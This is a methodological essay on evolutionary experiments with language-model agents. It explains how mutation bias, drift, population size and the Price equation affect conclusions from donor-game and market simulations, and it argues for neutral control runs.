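Suppose cooperators leave 20 per cent fewer copies than defectors, and rewriting makes 10 per cent of defectors' copies cooperative. Cooperators then settle at half of the population (10 ÷ 20), whereas they would die out without the rewriting.

A population that begins with no cooperators would be 40 per cent cooperators by generation 10. The curve would look as if cooperation had evolved, even though selection worked against cooperators in every generation.

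| Defectors' copies that turn cooperative | Cooperators' copies that turn to defection | Cooperators without selection | Cooperators when they leave 20% fewer copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 50% | 1% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 32% |
| 10% | 2% | 83% | 44% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

In the first three rows, which have no bias, cooperation rises from 1 to 32 per cent as mutation becomes more frequent. Frequent rewriting weakens the link between what a parent earned and what its offspring do, so cooperation stays closer to the level that rewriting alone would produce. A cooperation rate of 32 or 44 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that level, which a neutral control can measure.

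The selection rule also matters, because a bias in how the model writes new strategies can build up over generations only if some of the rewritten agents survive selection. Suppose a program keeps the top six of 12 agents, defectors always outscore cooperators, and the model makes half of the newcomers cooperative. Three of the 12 agents are then cooperators in every generation, and the next round of selection removes all three. Cooperation stays at 25 per cent because no cooperative newcomer survives to influence the next ones.

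### When every newcomer mutates

Frequent mutation can also destroy cooperation that selection would otherwise support. In *Dynamics of heuristics selection for cooperative behavior*, Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020) simulated 1,024 agents that each played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. An agent's genes set how strongly it responded to its neighbours' past behaviour, and a mutation flipped one random bit in a newborn's genes.

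Without mutation, the outcome depended on the starting population, and some runs ended with little cooperation. When 5 per cent of newborns mutated, every run with a one-round memory became highly cooperative. When every newborn mutated, cooperation almost vanished. The cooperative agents rewarded cooperation and punished defection, and mutating every newborn damaged those responses faster than selection could restore them.

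*Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* used a model where agents carry visible tags as well as strategies. It found that higher mutation rates mixed the population and favoured defectors, so cooperation needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost.

The donor game and the market rewrite every newcomer, which resembles the worst case in Cardoso and colleagues' simulation, but half of the donor-game agents survive unchanged each generation and most market agents survive each round. The size of each change also matters. A flipped bit could turn a strong positive response into a strong negative one, whereas a language model can keep a strategy's main idea and adjust its details. The mutation rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how faithfully strategies are inherited. Experimenters could measure inheritance directly by comparing how parents and offspring behave in the same situations.

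### When mutations are rare

The theory is simplest when mutations are rare enough that each new type either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population then nearly always consists of a single type. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that the long-run result then depends only on how often each type arises in a population of another type and how likely a single newcomer is to take over.

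Type A's takeover rate is the rate at which A arises among B multiplied by A's chance of taking over. Type B's takeover rate is the corresponding product for B arising among A. The share of time with only type A is A's takeover rate divided by the sum of the two takeover rates.

In a Moran process with 12 agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Default strategies, a single peaceful agent takes over an aggressive population in 16 per cent of runs, and a single aggressive agent takes over a peaceful one in about 0.4 per cent. If peaceful and aggressive mutants arise equally often, the population is peaceful 98 per cent of the time. That falls to 81 per cent if aggressive mutants arise ten times as often as peaceful ones, and to 30 per cent if they arise 100 times as often.

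Only the ratio of the mutation rates matters, so making all mutations rarer doesn't remove the bias. In Fudenberg and Imhof's example with three strategies and ten agents, the population spent 6 per cent of its time on one strategy when all mutations were equally likely, and 87 per cent when agents with that strategy were 100 times less likely to mutate. With 50 agents, the population still spent less than 1 per cent of its time on that strategy after the same change.

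Han and colleagues used the rare-mutation limit to calculate how payoff scaling affects defection. This limit is a convenient baseline, but in most experiments with language-model agents, new variants appear much more often than it assumes. The donor game, the personality model and the 512-user study all introduce more than one new variant per generation, so a new type usually meets others before it has taken over. Consistent with this, Willis and colleagues report that their populations fluctuate around a typical mix and do not settle on one label.

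### Which strategies are within reach

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that unequal mutation rates can reverse any disadvantage in a game, as long as selection is not infinitely strong. If one of two types always earns d units less, and fitness rises exponentially with payoff, the condition under rare mutation is:

The poorer type is more common if it arises more than e^(β × d × (N − 1)) times as often as the other.

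With 12 agents, β = 1 and a payoff gap of 0.1, the lower-payoff strategy has to arise only three times as often as the higher-payoff one to offset its disadvantage. At β = 4, it has to arise about 80 times as often. A biased model therefore has the most influence on small populations under weak selection.

García and Traulsen also examined which strategies a mutation can reach. They used eight strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each defined by its first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. When a mutation could turn any strategy into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths. Constant defection overtook it at a much lower selection strength when a mutation could change only one of the three parts at a time.

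Both versions used the same game and payoffs, but one allowed any change to a strategy, while the other allowed only one part to change at a time. This affects, for example, how defectors can give rise to tit-for-tat, which differs from constant defection in two parts, the first move and the reply to cooperation. A population of defectors can produce a tit-for-tat agent directly when any change is possible. When only one part can change, it first has to produce an intermediate strategy, which has to spread or mutate again before it disappears.

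A similar effect appeared in a public goods game that agents could sit out. With equal mutation rates, most agents ended up contributing and punishing free-riders. When agents that sat out were less likely to mutate into participants, sitting out could become the most common choice in larger populations under strong selection.

Rewriting a text is probably closer to the one-part-at-a-time version. A model asked to modify "donate 40 per cent at first" is more likely to write 45 per cent than to invent a way of punishing free-riders. If a useful strategy never appears in an experiment, it may be because the operator never produced it rather than because selection eliminated it. Experimenters can check this by adding a few agents with the missing strategy by hand.

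### Drift towards what the model expects

A language model that rewrites a strategy fills gaps with details that its training makes likely. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses the repeated version of this process as a chain of learners. Each learner sees what the previous one produced, combines it with its own prior expectations by Bayes' rule, and produces examples for the next. If each learner picks an interpretation at random according to the posterior probabilities, the chain converges to the prior regardless of where it started.

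Suppose learners expect 70 per cent of strategies to be generous and 30 per cent to be stingy, and each sees one example that identifies the previous strategy correctly nine times out of ten. A stingy strategy then has a 28 per cent chance of becoming generous at each handover, and a generous one has a 12 per cent chance of becoming stingy. If the first strategy is stingy, the chance of a generous one rises to 65 per cent after five handovers and 69 per cent after nine.

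These chances are u and v in the two-type model, and the prior is the level that rewriting alone would produce. If generous agents also left 20 per cent fewer copies, they would still make up 62 per cent of the population.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarizes research in which the speed of the drift depends on how much information is passed on at each step. When people learned a relationship between two quantities and passed it on, they converged on a straight rising line within one to four handovers, whatever data the first person saw. Later work found similar dynamics in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule.

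The exact result may not hold for language models, because a learner that always picks the most probable interpretation can exaggerate its bias instead of reproducing it. Researchers who use such chains to measure models' biases therefore need to know whether a model samples its answers or chooses them deterministically, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell. The donor game also breaks the assumption that each learner has one teacher. Each newcomer learns from six survivors, so the outcome no longer depends on the learners' biases alone.

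Perez and colleagues measured drift without assuming that models have priors. For each combination of model, task and text property, they fitted a straight line to predict the property's value after 50 rewritings from its value in the original text.

Value at the end = I + s × value at the start. (Here s is the slope of the line.)

Point of attraction: I ÷ (1 − s).

Strength of attraction: 1 − s.

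If donations followed such a line with I = 45 and s = 0.25, a chain that started at 20 per cent would end at 50 and one that started at 80 would end at 65, both moving toward a point of attraction at 60. Perez and colleagues found a point of attraction in every combination they tested. A chain that loses even a little of the original text will usually have one, so its strength and position are more informative than its existence.

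Testing a single rewriting can give the wrong impression. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first version was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine rewritings, the number of handovers in a ten-generation experiment, Llama's texts were much less toxic. With Llama 3 8B, a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's wording more random, strengthened the attraction for the two more constrained tasks but not for continuing a text.

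A more recent study, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), has chains of agents pass on knowledge about tasks whose rules the researchers know. Two controls distinguish knowledge lost along the chain from knowledge lost in the message. A similar design for social dilemmas could start with strategies that donate a known share and measure how much the last agent in the chain donates.

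For donor-game strategies, the closest evidence comes from Vallinder and Hughes's best runs. GPT-4o's newcomers were often less generous than the survivors, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were often more generous. We would expect this if the two models drifted towards different levels of generosity. But the newcomers had also read the survivors' scores and played in very different populations, so they may have been responding to what seemed to score well.

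## Population size and number of generations

Population size here means the number of agents that can replace or copy one another, not the size of the groups in which they play. Chance has a larger effect in small populations, and the number of generations limits how much chance and selection can change the population. Vallinder and Hughes ran 12 agents for ten generations, while Willis and colleagues ran 512 agents for 2,000 generations in their 2026 study.

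### How fast drift removes types

We can measure diversity as the chance that two agents picked at random carry different types. In a Moran process where every agent earns the same, two agents become identical only if one is the new copy and the other its parent. The chance that a random pair consists of the new copy and its parent is 2/N².

Diversity after one replacement: diversity before × (1 − 2/N²).

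Biologists usually count N replacements in a population of N as one generation, as *Population genetics* (2024) does. By that count, diversity halves in about four generations with 12 agents and in about 180 generations with 512 agents.

Suppose 12 agents start with 12 different strategies that all earn the same. After ten generations, or 120 replacements, diversity falls to 19 per cent of its starting value. An average of 1.5 strategies remain, and in 54 per cent of runs every agent has the same one. This uniformity could easily be mistaken for evidence that the population had found the best strategy, even though all 12 earn the same. With 512 agents, 96 per cent of the diversity would remain after ten generations.

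Complete takeovers also take longer in large populations. If two equally good types each start with half of the population, one takes over after about eight generations with 12 agents and about 355 with 512. For 128 agents, the formula behind these figures predicts an average of 11,357 replacements before a takeover, close to the average of 11,269 that *Species diversity in a metacommunity with patches connected by periodic coalescence* (2019) found across 10,000 simulated runs.

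### When selection outweighs luck

As a rule of thumb, selection determines whether a type takes over or dies out only if the type's relative advantage is large compared with 1/N, where N is the population size. 1/N is about 8 per cent for 12 agents and 0.2 per cent for 512. The table gives the share of Moran runs in which the better of two types takes over when each starts with half the population, calculated with the fixation formula.

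| Advantage in fitness | 12 agents | 512 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 56% |
| 1% | 51% | 93% |
| 10% | 64% | Practically 100% |
| 50% | 92% | Practically 100% |

In the 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o wrote refined strategies for cooperative, neutral and aggressive agents. Without noise, the cooperative and neutral agents using these strategies earn about 13 per cent more than the aggressive ones, whatever the mix. In a population of N = 12 agents, this advantage is only 1.6 times 1/N, so aggressive agents should still win fairly often.

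Aggressive takeovers from four agents: (1.132⁴ − 1) ÷ (1.132¹² − 1) = 19 per cent.

Aggressive takeovers from eight agents: (1.132⁸ − 1) ÷ (1.132¹² − 1) = 49 per cent.

With 12 agents, Willis and colleagues found aggressive takeover rates of exactly 19 per cent from the balanced start and 49 per cent from the aggressive one. With 120 agents in the same proportions, the formula gives about one takeover in 20,000 runs and 0.7 per cent, respectively. The larger population would therefore make aggression almost certain to lose from either start, even with the same strategies and payoffs.

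Under the Fermi rule, the selective advantage is β times the payoff gap. At β = 1, a gap of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 hardly matters among 12 agents but usually decides the outcome among 512.

A large population also amplifies small biases unrelated to payoffs. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had GPT-4o agents agree on a name for an object, either "Dog" or "Cat", with no reward for either. In each interaction, one agent named the object and another added the answer to its memory. With eight agents, the winning name varied from run to run. With 800, a weak preference in the model made "Cat" win consistently. In Tanaka's theory, the population size at which bias begins to outweigh chance is inversely proportional to the strength of the bias.

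More agents therefore make results more repeatable, but repeatable results can still come from the model's habits instead of from selection by payoff.

### How many agents really act as parents

The number of agents in a population can be a poor guide to how fast it drifts, because some agents leave many copies and others none. Biologists correct for this with the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift equally fast. In the idealised population, every member of the new generation picks its parent at random. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, apply the idea to ideas and habits that people learn from each other. For a population of constant size, they use this formula:

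Effective size: (N − 1) ÷ variance in the number of copies per agent.

An agent that survives counts as one copy of itself. If a program keeps six of 12 agents and copies each once, six agents have two copies and six have none. The variance in the number of copies is 1, and the effective size is 11. If the program instead chooses a survivor at random to copy for each of the six open places, some survivors leave several copies, and the effective size falls to 7.8. If only three agents survive and each is copied three times, the effective size is 3.7.

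The table compares the rules when all strategies are equally good and scores depend only on luck.

| Rule | Effective size with 12 agents | Generations until diversity halves, 12 agents | Same, 512 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran process, N replacements | 6.5 | 4.1 | 177 |
| Keep half, one copy each | 11 | 7.3 | 354 |
| Keep half, newcomers pick a survivor at random | 7.8 | 5.0 | 236 |
| Keep a quarter, three copies each | 3.7 | 2.2 | 118 |
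| Fermi rule, one comparison per agent | 15 | 10.1 | 472 |

Truncation that keeps half of the agents doesn't necessarily cause faster drift than a Moran process, in which an agent can leave several copies within a generation or disappear before leaving any. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) examines processes between those two models and finds that replacing more of the population at once slows drift per generation. Truncation causes severe drift when it keeps only a small share of the agents or when success is inherited.

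Inherited success matters because the same families are selected repeatedly. *A quantitative genetic model of background selection in humans* traces this point to the geneticist Alan Robertson, who observed that if fitness is heritable, the offspring of large families tend to have large families too. When a reliably better strategy takes over under truncation selection, everything inherited with it spreads too, including phrases and habits that never affected its score. For example, a polite tone could take over a population this way.

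Plant breeders face the same problem. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* describes a maize experiment in which researchers selected ten plants per population in each generation. The populations' effective sizes at the first measurement ranged from 3.1 to 13.5. *Evolutionary computing to assemble standing genetic diversity and achieve long‐term genetic gain* simulated breeding with truncation selection, and no diversity was left by generation 100 in any setting. Having more offspring to choose from gave better results early on but worse results after progress had stalled.

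A single generation with few individuals can also have a lasting effect. Deffner and colleagues calculate that a population of 1,000 that shrank to ten individuals ten generations ago has an effective size of only about 92. The same could happen in a simulation that removes every agent below a fixed score and refills the population from a few survivors.

### Short runs, takeovers and long-run averages

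The same rule can give three kinds of result, depending on when the experimenter stops.

The result of a short run under weak selection mostly reflects the starting mix of strategies. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Default strategies and the Fermi rule at β = 1, a population that starts with eight aggressive agents out of 12 would still have six or seven after ten generations, on average. Strong selection can change a population a lot in that time, but the result still depends on which strategies the model happened to write at the start.

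Knowing which type reached fixation is not enough to determine how long the run took or whether the losing type could come back. In one run that Willis and colleagues illustrate from the aggressive start, the neutral agents disappeared first, and only aggressive agents were left after 29 replacements, which is fewer than three generations by the biologists' count.

The result of a long run with mutation is an average over a population that keeps changing. No type is lost for good, so the starting mix of types eventually stops affecting the result.

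| Experiment | Agents | Length | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor game | 12 | 10 generations | Short run |
| Market | 20 | 25 rounds | Short run |
| Tournaments with classic strategies | 24 | 5 phases | Short run |
| Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents | 12 | Until one type is left | Winner |
| Personality descriptions | 30 | 1,000 generations | Long-run average |
| 512 simulated users | 512 | 2,000 generations | Long-run average |

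The number of rounds can be a misleading measure of generations when the number of removals varies. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the version that fined wrong answers replaced about 19 agents per run, and the version that charged for tokens replaced almost 50. Over 25 rounds, the population of 20 therefore turned over less than once in the first version and more than twice in the second.

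To estimate a long-run average, a simulation must run until its starting mix has little effect on the result. In the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, mutation alone would halve any deviation from an even split between attitudes every 138 generations, so the starting mix would have almost no effect after 2,000 generations.

It also means that the last 100 generations of a run are not independent observations. If the Collective share is unusually high in generation 1,901, it will probably still be high in generation 1,950, so the precision comes mainly from the 100 independent runs.

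The same mutation rate would have very different effects in a small population. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives the quantity that determines how much diversity persists when payoffs have no effect.

Diversity parameter: θ = 2 × effective size × mutation rate.

In the 512-agent study, θ is about 6.8, since 0.5 per cent of labels mutate per generation. Two random agents would have inherited the same label from a common ancestor without mutation only 13 per cent of the time. With 12 agents, θ would be 0.15 and the figure would be 87 per cent. One label would nearly always dominate the small population, and occasionally another would replace it, so an average over 100 generations would mostly depend on which label happened to be most common during that time.

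### Why populations are small, and what frozen strategies leave out

The main reason to use 12 agents is cost. In 2024, one run of the donor game by Vallinder and Hughes cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A run required 1,440 donation decisions and 66 new strategies, so each query to Claude cost about 0.7 cents.

In the main experiment of Willis and colleagues (2026), agents made about 49 billion moves. Querying a model for each move, at 0.7 cents per query, would have cost over $300 million. The experiment was affordable because the models wrote 9,216 strategies once, and the program then replayed them as code.

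Experimenters can also read and test code before a run, and using code avoids the mistakes language models make when they choose one move at a time. Willis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models failed to detect that an opponent was copying their moves.

A frozen strategy can respond only in ways its author foresaw. If three opponents start alternating between cooperation and defection, a live agent might notice the pattern and try something new, while a program that only counts last round's cooperators will keep applying its rule.

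The population also can't invent new strategies, unlike the newcomers in the donor game. The simulation may therefore underestimate how well agents could learn both to cooperate and to exploit each other.

Mistakes in the programs also stay fixed. Willis and colleagues kept programs with faulty strategic logic if the code ran, because they wanted to measure what the models produced. An agent making decisions during the simulation might correct such a mistake after a few bad rounds.

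A sensible compromise is to run the large population as code, then give live models a sample of the situations that arose and compare their choices with those of their programs. If the choices often differ, the results apply to the programs but perhaps not to assistants that make each decision as it arises.

### Choosing the number of agents, generations and runs

The choice of population size starts with the smallest advantage worth detecting. For a Moran process in which two types each start as half the population, the fixation formula gives a simple guide to that size.

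Agents needed for the better type to win nine runs in ten: about 4.4 ÷ advantage.

An advantage of 10 per cent requires about 45 agents, and one of 1 per cent requires about 440. The number of generations also depends on the size of the advantage.

Generations for the better type to grow from 50 to 90 per cent: about 2.2 ÷ advantage.

That is about 22 generations for a 10 per cent advantage and 220 for a 1 per cent advantage, counting N replacements as one generation. The Fermi rule takes about twice as long when every agent makes one comparison per generation and the advantage is defined as β times the payoff gap. These figures assume a constant advantage. If payoffs depend strongly on the population's mix, it is better to simulate the planned experiment with rough payoffs first.

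The last choice is the number of runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a type wins more or less often than its neutral baseline, an experimenter needs roughly:

Runs: 8 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d².

Here p is the baseline and d is the difference to detect, both as fractions. Comparing two conditions takes about twice as many runs per condition. The formula is unreliable below about 20 runs, so the smallest numbers in this table come from exact probabilities.

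| Advantage | Runs with 12 agents | Runs with 50 agents | Runs with 512 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 100 | About 10 | 6 |
| 1% | About 9,000 | About 500 | About 10 |

Small populations can detect small advantages, but only with a great many runs. This is cheap with code and usually unaffordable with live models.

Five runs are too few for most purposes. If a measure is as likely to rise as to fall, it will move in the same direction in all five runs one time in 16 (6.25 per cent). GPT-4o's decline in all five donor-game runs therefore misses the usual 5 per cent significance threshold if we count only directions, though six runs in agreement would meet it.

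Larger samples can also make an apparent effect disappear. With 100 runs per condition, Zúñiga Bolívar found that noise made cooperative takeovers more common for Gemini 3.1 Pro's Default strategies. With 500 runs, noise made them 6 percentage points less common, and Zúñiga Bolívar attributes the earlier result to chance. Differences between two such effects are even harder to measure. Noise reduced cooperative takeovers by an average of 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the uncertainty in that 7-point difference is about 8 points.

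For averages such as welfare or the share of a label, the required number depends on how much runs differ from each other.

Runs per condition: 16 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ difference to detect)².

In the common-pool game with groups of four, the standard deviation of the Collective share across runs was roughly 20 percentage points, judging by the published standard error. Detecting a 10-point difference between two such conditions would take about 64 runs of each.

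These formulas count runs rather than agents because agents in the same run are not independent. They share ancestors and have played with each other, so a founder that spread by luck can influence all of them. Pilgrim and colleagues had 15,000 observations of agents answering a question, but treated each condition as ten data points, one per run. This was right, especially since eight of the ten final populations in the token market each descended from a single founder.

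If an experiment has five runs of 12 agents and the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.8, the 60 agents provide about as much information as six independent ones. Adding agents to each run would barely help, while adding five more runs would double the information.

To support a claim about the model that wrote the strategies, the experimenter should count each separately written set of strategies, rather than each run, as one observation.

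## Testing whether selection caused the change

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't exclude biased rewriting as a cause of the rise in cooperation among their Claude agents.

To test for such a bias, they propose comparing the strategies of new agents in a fixed background population, but leave this for future work. Without a fixed background, a newcomer might give more than its predecessors only because it joined a more generous population.

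### Newcomers among fixed partners

One way to run the test is:

1. Save the strategies of the six survivors and the six newcomers from one generation.
2. Define five partners whose records never change, such as recipients that gave 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent in the previous round.
3. Ask the model four times how much each agent would give each partner.
4. Compare the newcomers' average donation with the survivors' average.

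If the survivors give these partners 55 per cent and the newcomers give 60, rewriting added 5 percentage points. Testing one handover takes 240 decisions. At the price Vallinder and Hughes paid for Claude, that would have cost about $1.70, or about $15 for all nine handovers in a run.

A 5-point increase could still have two causes. The model may tend toward generosity whatever advice it reads, or it may have responded to the higher scores on the more generous advice by making the newcomers more generous still. To distinguish these, the experimenter can shuffle the scores among the six pieces of advice and have the model write the newcomers again. If the newcomers are just as generous, the scores did not cause the increase.

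### The Price equation

The fixed-partner test measures rewriting. To compare its effect with that of selection, we can use an equation that George Price published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

Change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is an agent's trait, such as the share it donates, and w is its fitness, measured as its number of descendants relative to the average. An agent that survives counts as its own descendant. Δz is the average trait of an agent's descendants minus the agent's own trait. E means the average over all agents in the old generation.

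In words, the change in the average is the sum of two parts:

- **Selection**, the covariance, is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more descendants.
- **Transmission** is the average difference between descendants and their parents, with more weight on parents that leave more descendants.

The equation follows from writing the new average of z as the average of w × (z + Δz), since each parent contributes in proportion to its descendants. Subtracting the old average of z leaves two terms. The first is the average of w × z minus the average of z, which equals the covariance of w and z because w averages 1. The second is the average of w × Δz. Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, which holds for any data and makes no predictions by itself.

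Suppose 12 agents play the donor game. The six survivors donate 55 per cent and the six removed agents donate 45, so the average is 50. Each survivor has a fitness of 2, because it stays in the population and accounts for one newcomer. Each removed agent has a fitness of 0.

Selection: (6 × 2 × 55 + 6 × 0 × 45) ÷ 12 − 50 = +5 points.

If the newcomers donate 60 per cent, the new average is 57.5, so transmission adds 2.5 points. If they donate 40 per cent, the new average is 47.5, so transmission subtracts 7.5 points and cooperation declines even though selection favours it.

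The same rise to 57.5 per cent can also occur without selection, or against it:

| Survivors donate | Removed agents donate | Newcomers donate | Selection | Transmission | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 60% | +5 | +2.5 | 57.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 0 | +7.5 | 57.5% |
| 45% | 55% | 70% | −5 | +12.5 | 57.5% |
| 55% | 45% | 40% | +5 | −7.5 | 47.5% |

In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated the first three situations with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each singer learned from five singers in the previous generation, and songs became simpler in all three versions. In one version, simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some details. In the third, learners preferred complicated songs but forgot so much that songs still became simpler. The three curves of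 song complexity look almost identical.

Nettle explains that biologists can usually infer selection from a steady trend because genetic copying errors rarely have a consistent direction. But people change what they pass on in consistent directions, so the same inference is unsafe for culture, and probably just as unsafe for strategies that a language model rewrites.

### What the equation leaves open

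Vallinder and Hughes published each agent's average donation in every generation for the best run of each model, and marked which agents were new. Readers could therefore calculate both terms for those three runs, but they would need to interpret the results carefully.

Chance can make the selection term large, and the workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* warns that it may inflate the covariance. If donations among 12 agents have a standard deviation of 15 points, keeping six agents at random typically produces a selection term of about 4.5 points in either direction. A value of +5 in one generation is therefore weak evidence. An average of +5 over nine handovers would be much stronger evidence, because chance would typically move that average by only about 1.5 points.

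Gardner notes that theorists often remove this luck by using an agent's expected fitness instead of the number of descendants it happened to leave. Biologists can rarely observe expected fitness, but researchers running a simulation can estimate it by replaying the same generation many times with different pairings.

The transmission term also includes effects other than rewriting. Suppose the survivors donate 55 per cent in one generation and 58 per cent in the next because their partners have become more generous. If newcomers donate 60 per cent, transmission is 4 points, of which 1.5 come from survivors whose strategies haven't changed. Measuring every agent's donations with the same fixed partners removes this part.

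A newcomer's parent is also hard to identify. In Gardner's version, every descendant has exactly one parent, but a donor-game newcomer reads the advice of six survivors. Nettle's version allows several parents, and the example above gives all six equal credit. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* points out that the standard equation applies only under certain assumptions about how parents and offspring are linked.

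For example, suppose the top-scoring survivor donates 60 per cent and all six newcomers copy it exactly. If the six survivors get equal credit for the newcomers, selection accounts for 5 points of the change and transmission for 2.5. If the top scorer gets all the credit, selection accounts for 7.5 points and transmission for none. Only the first calculation points to biased rewriting. The experimenter can't tell which is right from the donation figures alone, and has to change what newcomers read and see how they respond.

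### A neutral control in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their October 2026 market study partly in response to this weakness in the donor-game experiment. The market study is about arithmetic rather than cooperation, but it shows what a neutral control can reveal.

Agents paid fines for wrong answers in one market and paid for tokens in the other. In both, rewritten copies of top earners replaced bankrupt agents. All the system prompts descended from one short text that told the agent to submit a numeric answer. In each of the 25 rounds, all 20 agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

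Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had information about how the market paid, so neither could tailor its output to what the market rewarded. In the neutral condition, the program chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with the same ten sets of questions in all three. These are the averages in the first and last rounds:

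| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Founders with descendants at the end | Agents descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

The changes are visible in the prompts' wording. Late prompts in the first market included "Double-check your calculations", and some in the second included "Silence is mandatory".

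Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 before correction). But a test with ten runs can easily miss a real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out some bias towards longer, more accurate answers. Without the neutral condition, a reader would have credited selection with the whole 57-point rise in the first market.

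The control also changed one of the conclusions. When Pilgrim and colleagues compared the first round with the last, all four changes in the two markets were significant. When they instead compared the last round with that of the neutral control, the rise in token use in the first market was no longer significant (agents ended at 443 tokens, compared with 383 in the control). They therefore attribute only the other three changes to selection: the rise in accuracy in the first market, and the falls in accuracy and token use in the second.

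The control probably overstates the bias in the first market, the one with fines, because it rewrote far more prompts. About 48 replacement agents per run answered at least one question in the control, compared with about 19 in the market with fines. If the drift in accuracy is proportional to the number of rewrites, it would account for about 11 of the 57 points rather than 29. This rough correction suggests that selection did more than the direct comparison implies.

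In the market that charged for tokens, turnover was almost the same as in the control. Accuracy ended 27 points below its starting level but 57 points below the control. If rewriting raised accuracy in this market too, the 27-point fall understates the effect of selection, which also had to offset that rise.

The number of founders with surviving descendants shows how unequally agents reproduced. With similar turnover, the token market ended with 1.3 such founders on average and the control with 6.7, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain. The market with fines also ended with fewer than the control, although it replaced fewer agents. Replacing 19 agents at random would have left about ten.

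These counts do not identify the trait that helped a family spread. Always choosing parents from the top five also concentrates descent in a few families, even if the ranking is mostly due to luck. The experiment used only one model, and Pilgrim and colleagues had adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds after a pilot. A different instruction might well produce a different neutral trend.

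### When one trait drags another along

Accuracy fell sharply in the second market even though agents were never charged for mistakes. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 without selection. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right, so selection for short answers also removed correct ones. Biologists call characteristics that change together in this way correlated traits.

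The same could happen with cooperation. Suppose long strategies tend to be more generous and better at avoiding errors. If selection favours fewer errors, generosity will rise even if giving brings no benefit. The selection term of the Price equation for generosity would be positive in every generation, because that term is a covariance, which measures association and not cause.

To test whether selection favored generosity itself, an experimenter can copy an agent's strategy, raise the copy's stated donations by 10 points, leave everything else unchanged and have both versions play in the same population. If the more generous copy does not score higher, the rise in generosity is probably a side effect. It also helps to measure traits that the game doesn't reward, such as length, politeness and complexity, because selection may be acting on one of them.

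### Testing the rewriting step by itself

Before running a full experiment, it helps to check how the model changes strategies without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) did this for small computer programs. They had a language model rewrite a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, regardless of how well the program would have worked.

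The chains kept returning to the same few forms. In 87 per cent of them, more than 93 per cent of rewritings repeated a structure that had already appeared, and the changes were mostly to details such as turning left instead of right. Changing the instructions or the model affected how quickly this happened but did not prevent it. A classical mutation method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, did not produce comparable convergence.

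Rewriting can therefore reduce variety as well as push a trait in one direction, so strategies can become nearly identical even without selection or drift.

For a donor-game experiment, a similar test could start with one stingy, one moderate and one generous strategy, and rewrite each nine times in each of 50 separate chains. The 1,350 rewrites would cost about $10 at 0.7 cents each. The final strategies could then play against the fixed partners described above. The main limitation is that a chain passes on one text at a time, whereas donor-game newcomers read six with scores attached, so this test can't replace a control run of the full simulation.

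### A neutral control for a cooperation experiment

In the arithmetic market, an agent's answers did not depend on what other agents did. In a social dilemma they usually do, so the control agents must also play the full game. The simplest version of the donor-game experiment with a control would work like this:

1. The model writes 12 starting strategies, which the program uses for one normal run and one control run.
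2. Both populations play the game and receive scores.
3. The normal run keeps the six highest scorers. The control keeps six agents at random.
4. Six newcomers in each run read the survivors' advice and write their own strategies.

Using the same starting strategies makes the comparison more precise, because the agents' initial generosity varied a lot between donor-game runs. Both runs also replace six agents per generation, so rewriting happens equally often.

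Turnover is harder to match when agents leave only after going bankrupt. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes a solution used in an artificial ecology. The program records the time of every birth and death in a normal run, then repeats the simulation with births and deaths at the same times but chooses at random which agents reproduce and which die. In the market with fines, this method would have given a control with about 19 replacements per run instead of 48.

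### True and false labels

In the original donor game, the prompt describes the advice as coming from "the best-performing 50% of the previous generation, along with their final scores". In a control run without this selection, that description would be false. If the experimenter removes it from the control only, the two runs differ in both selection and wording, and the wording may affect what newcomers write.

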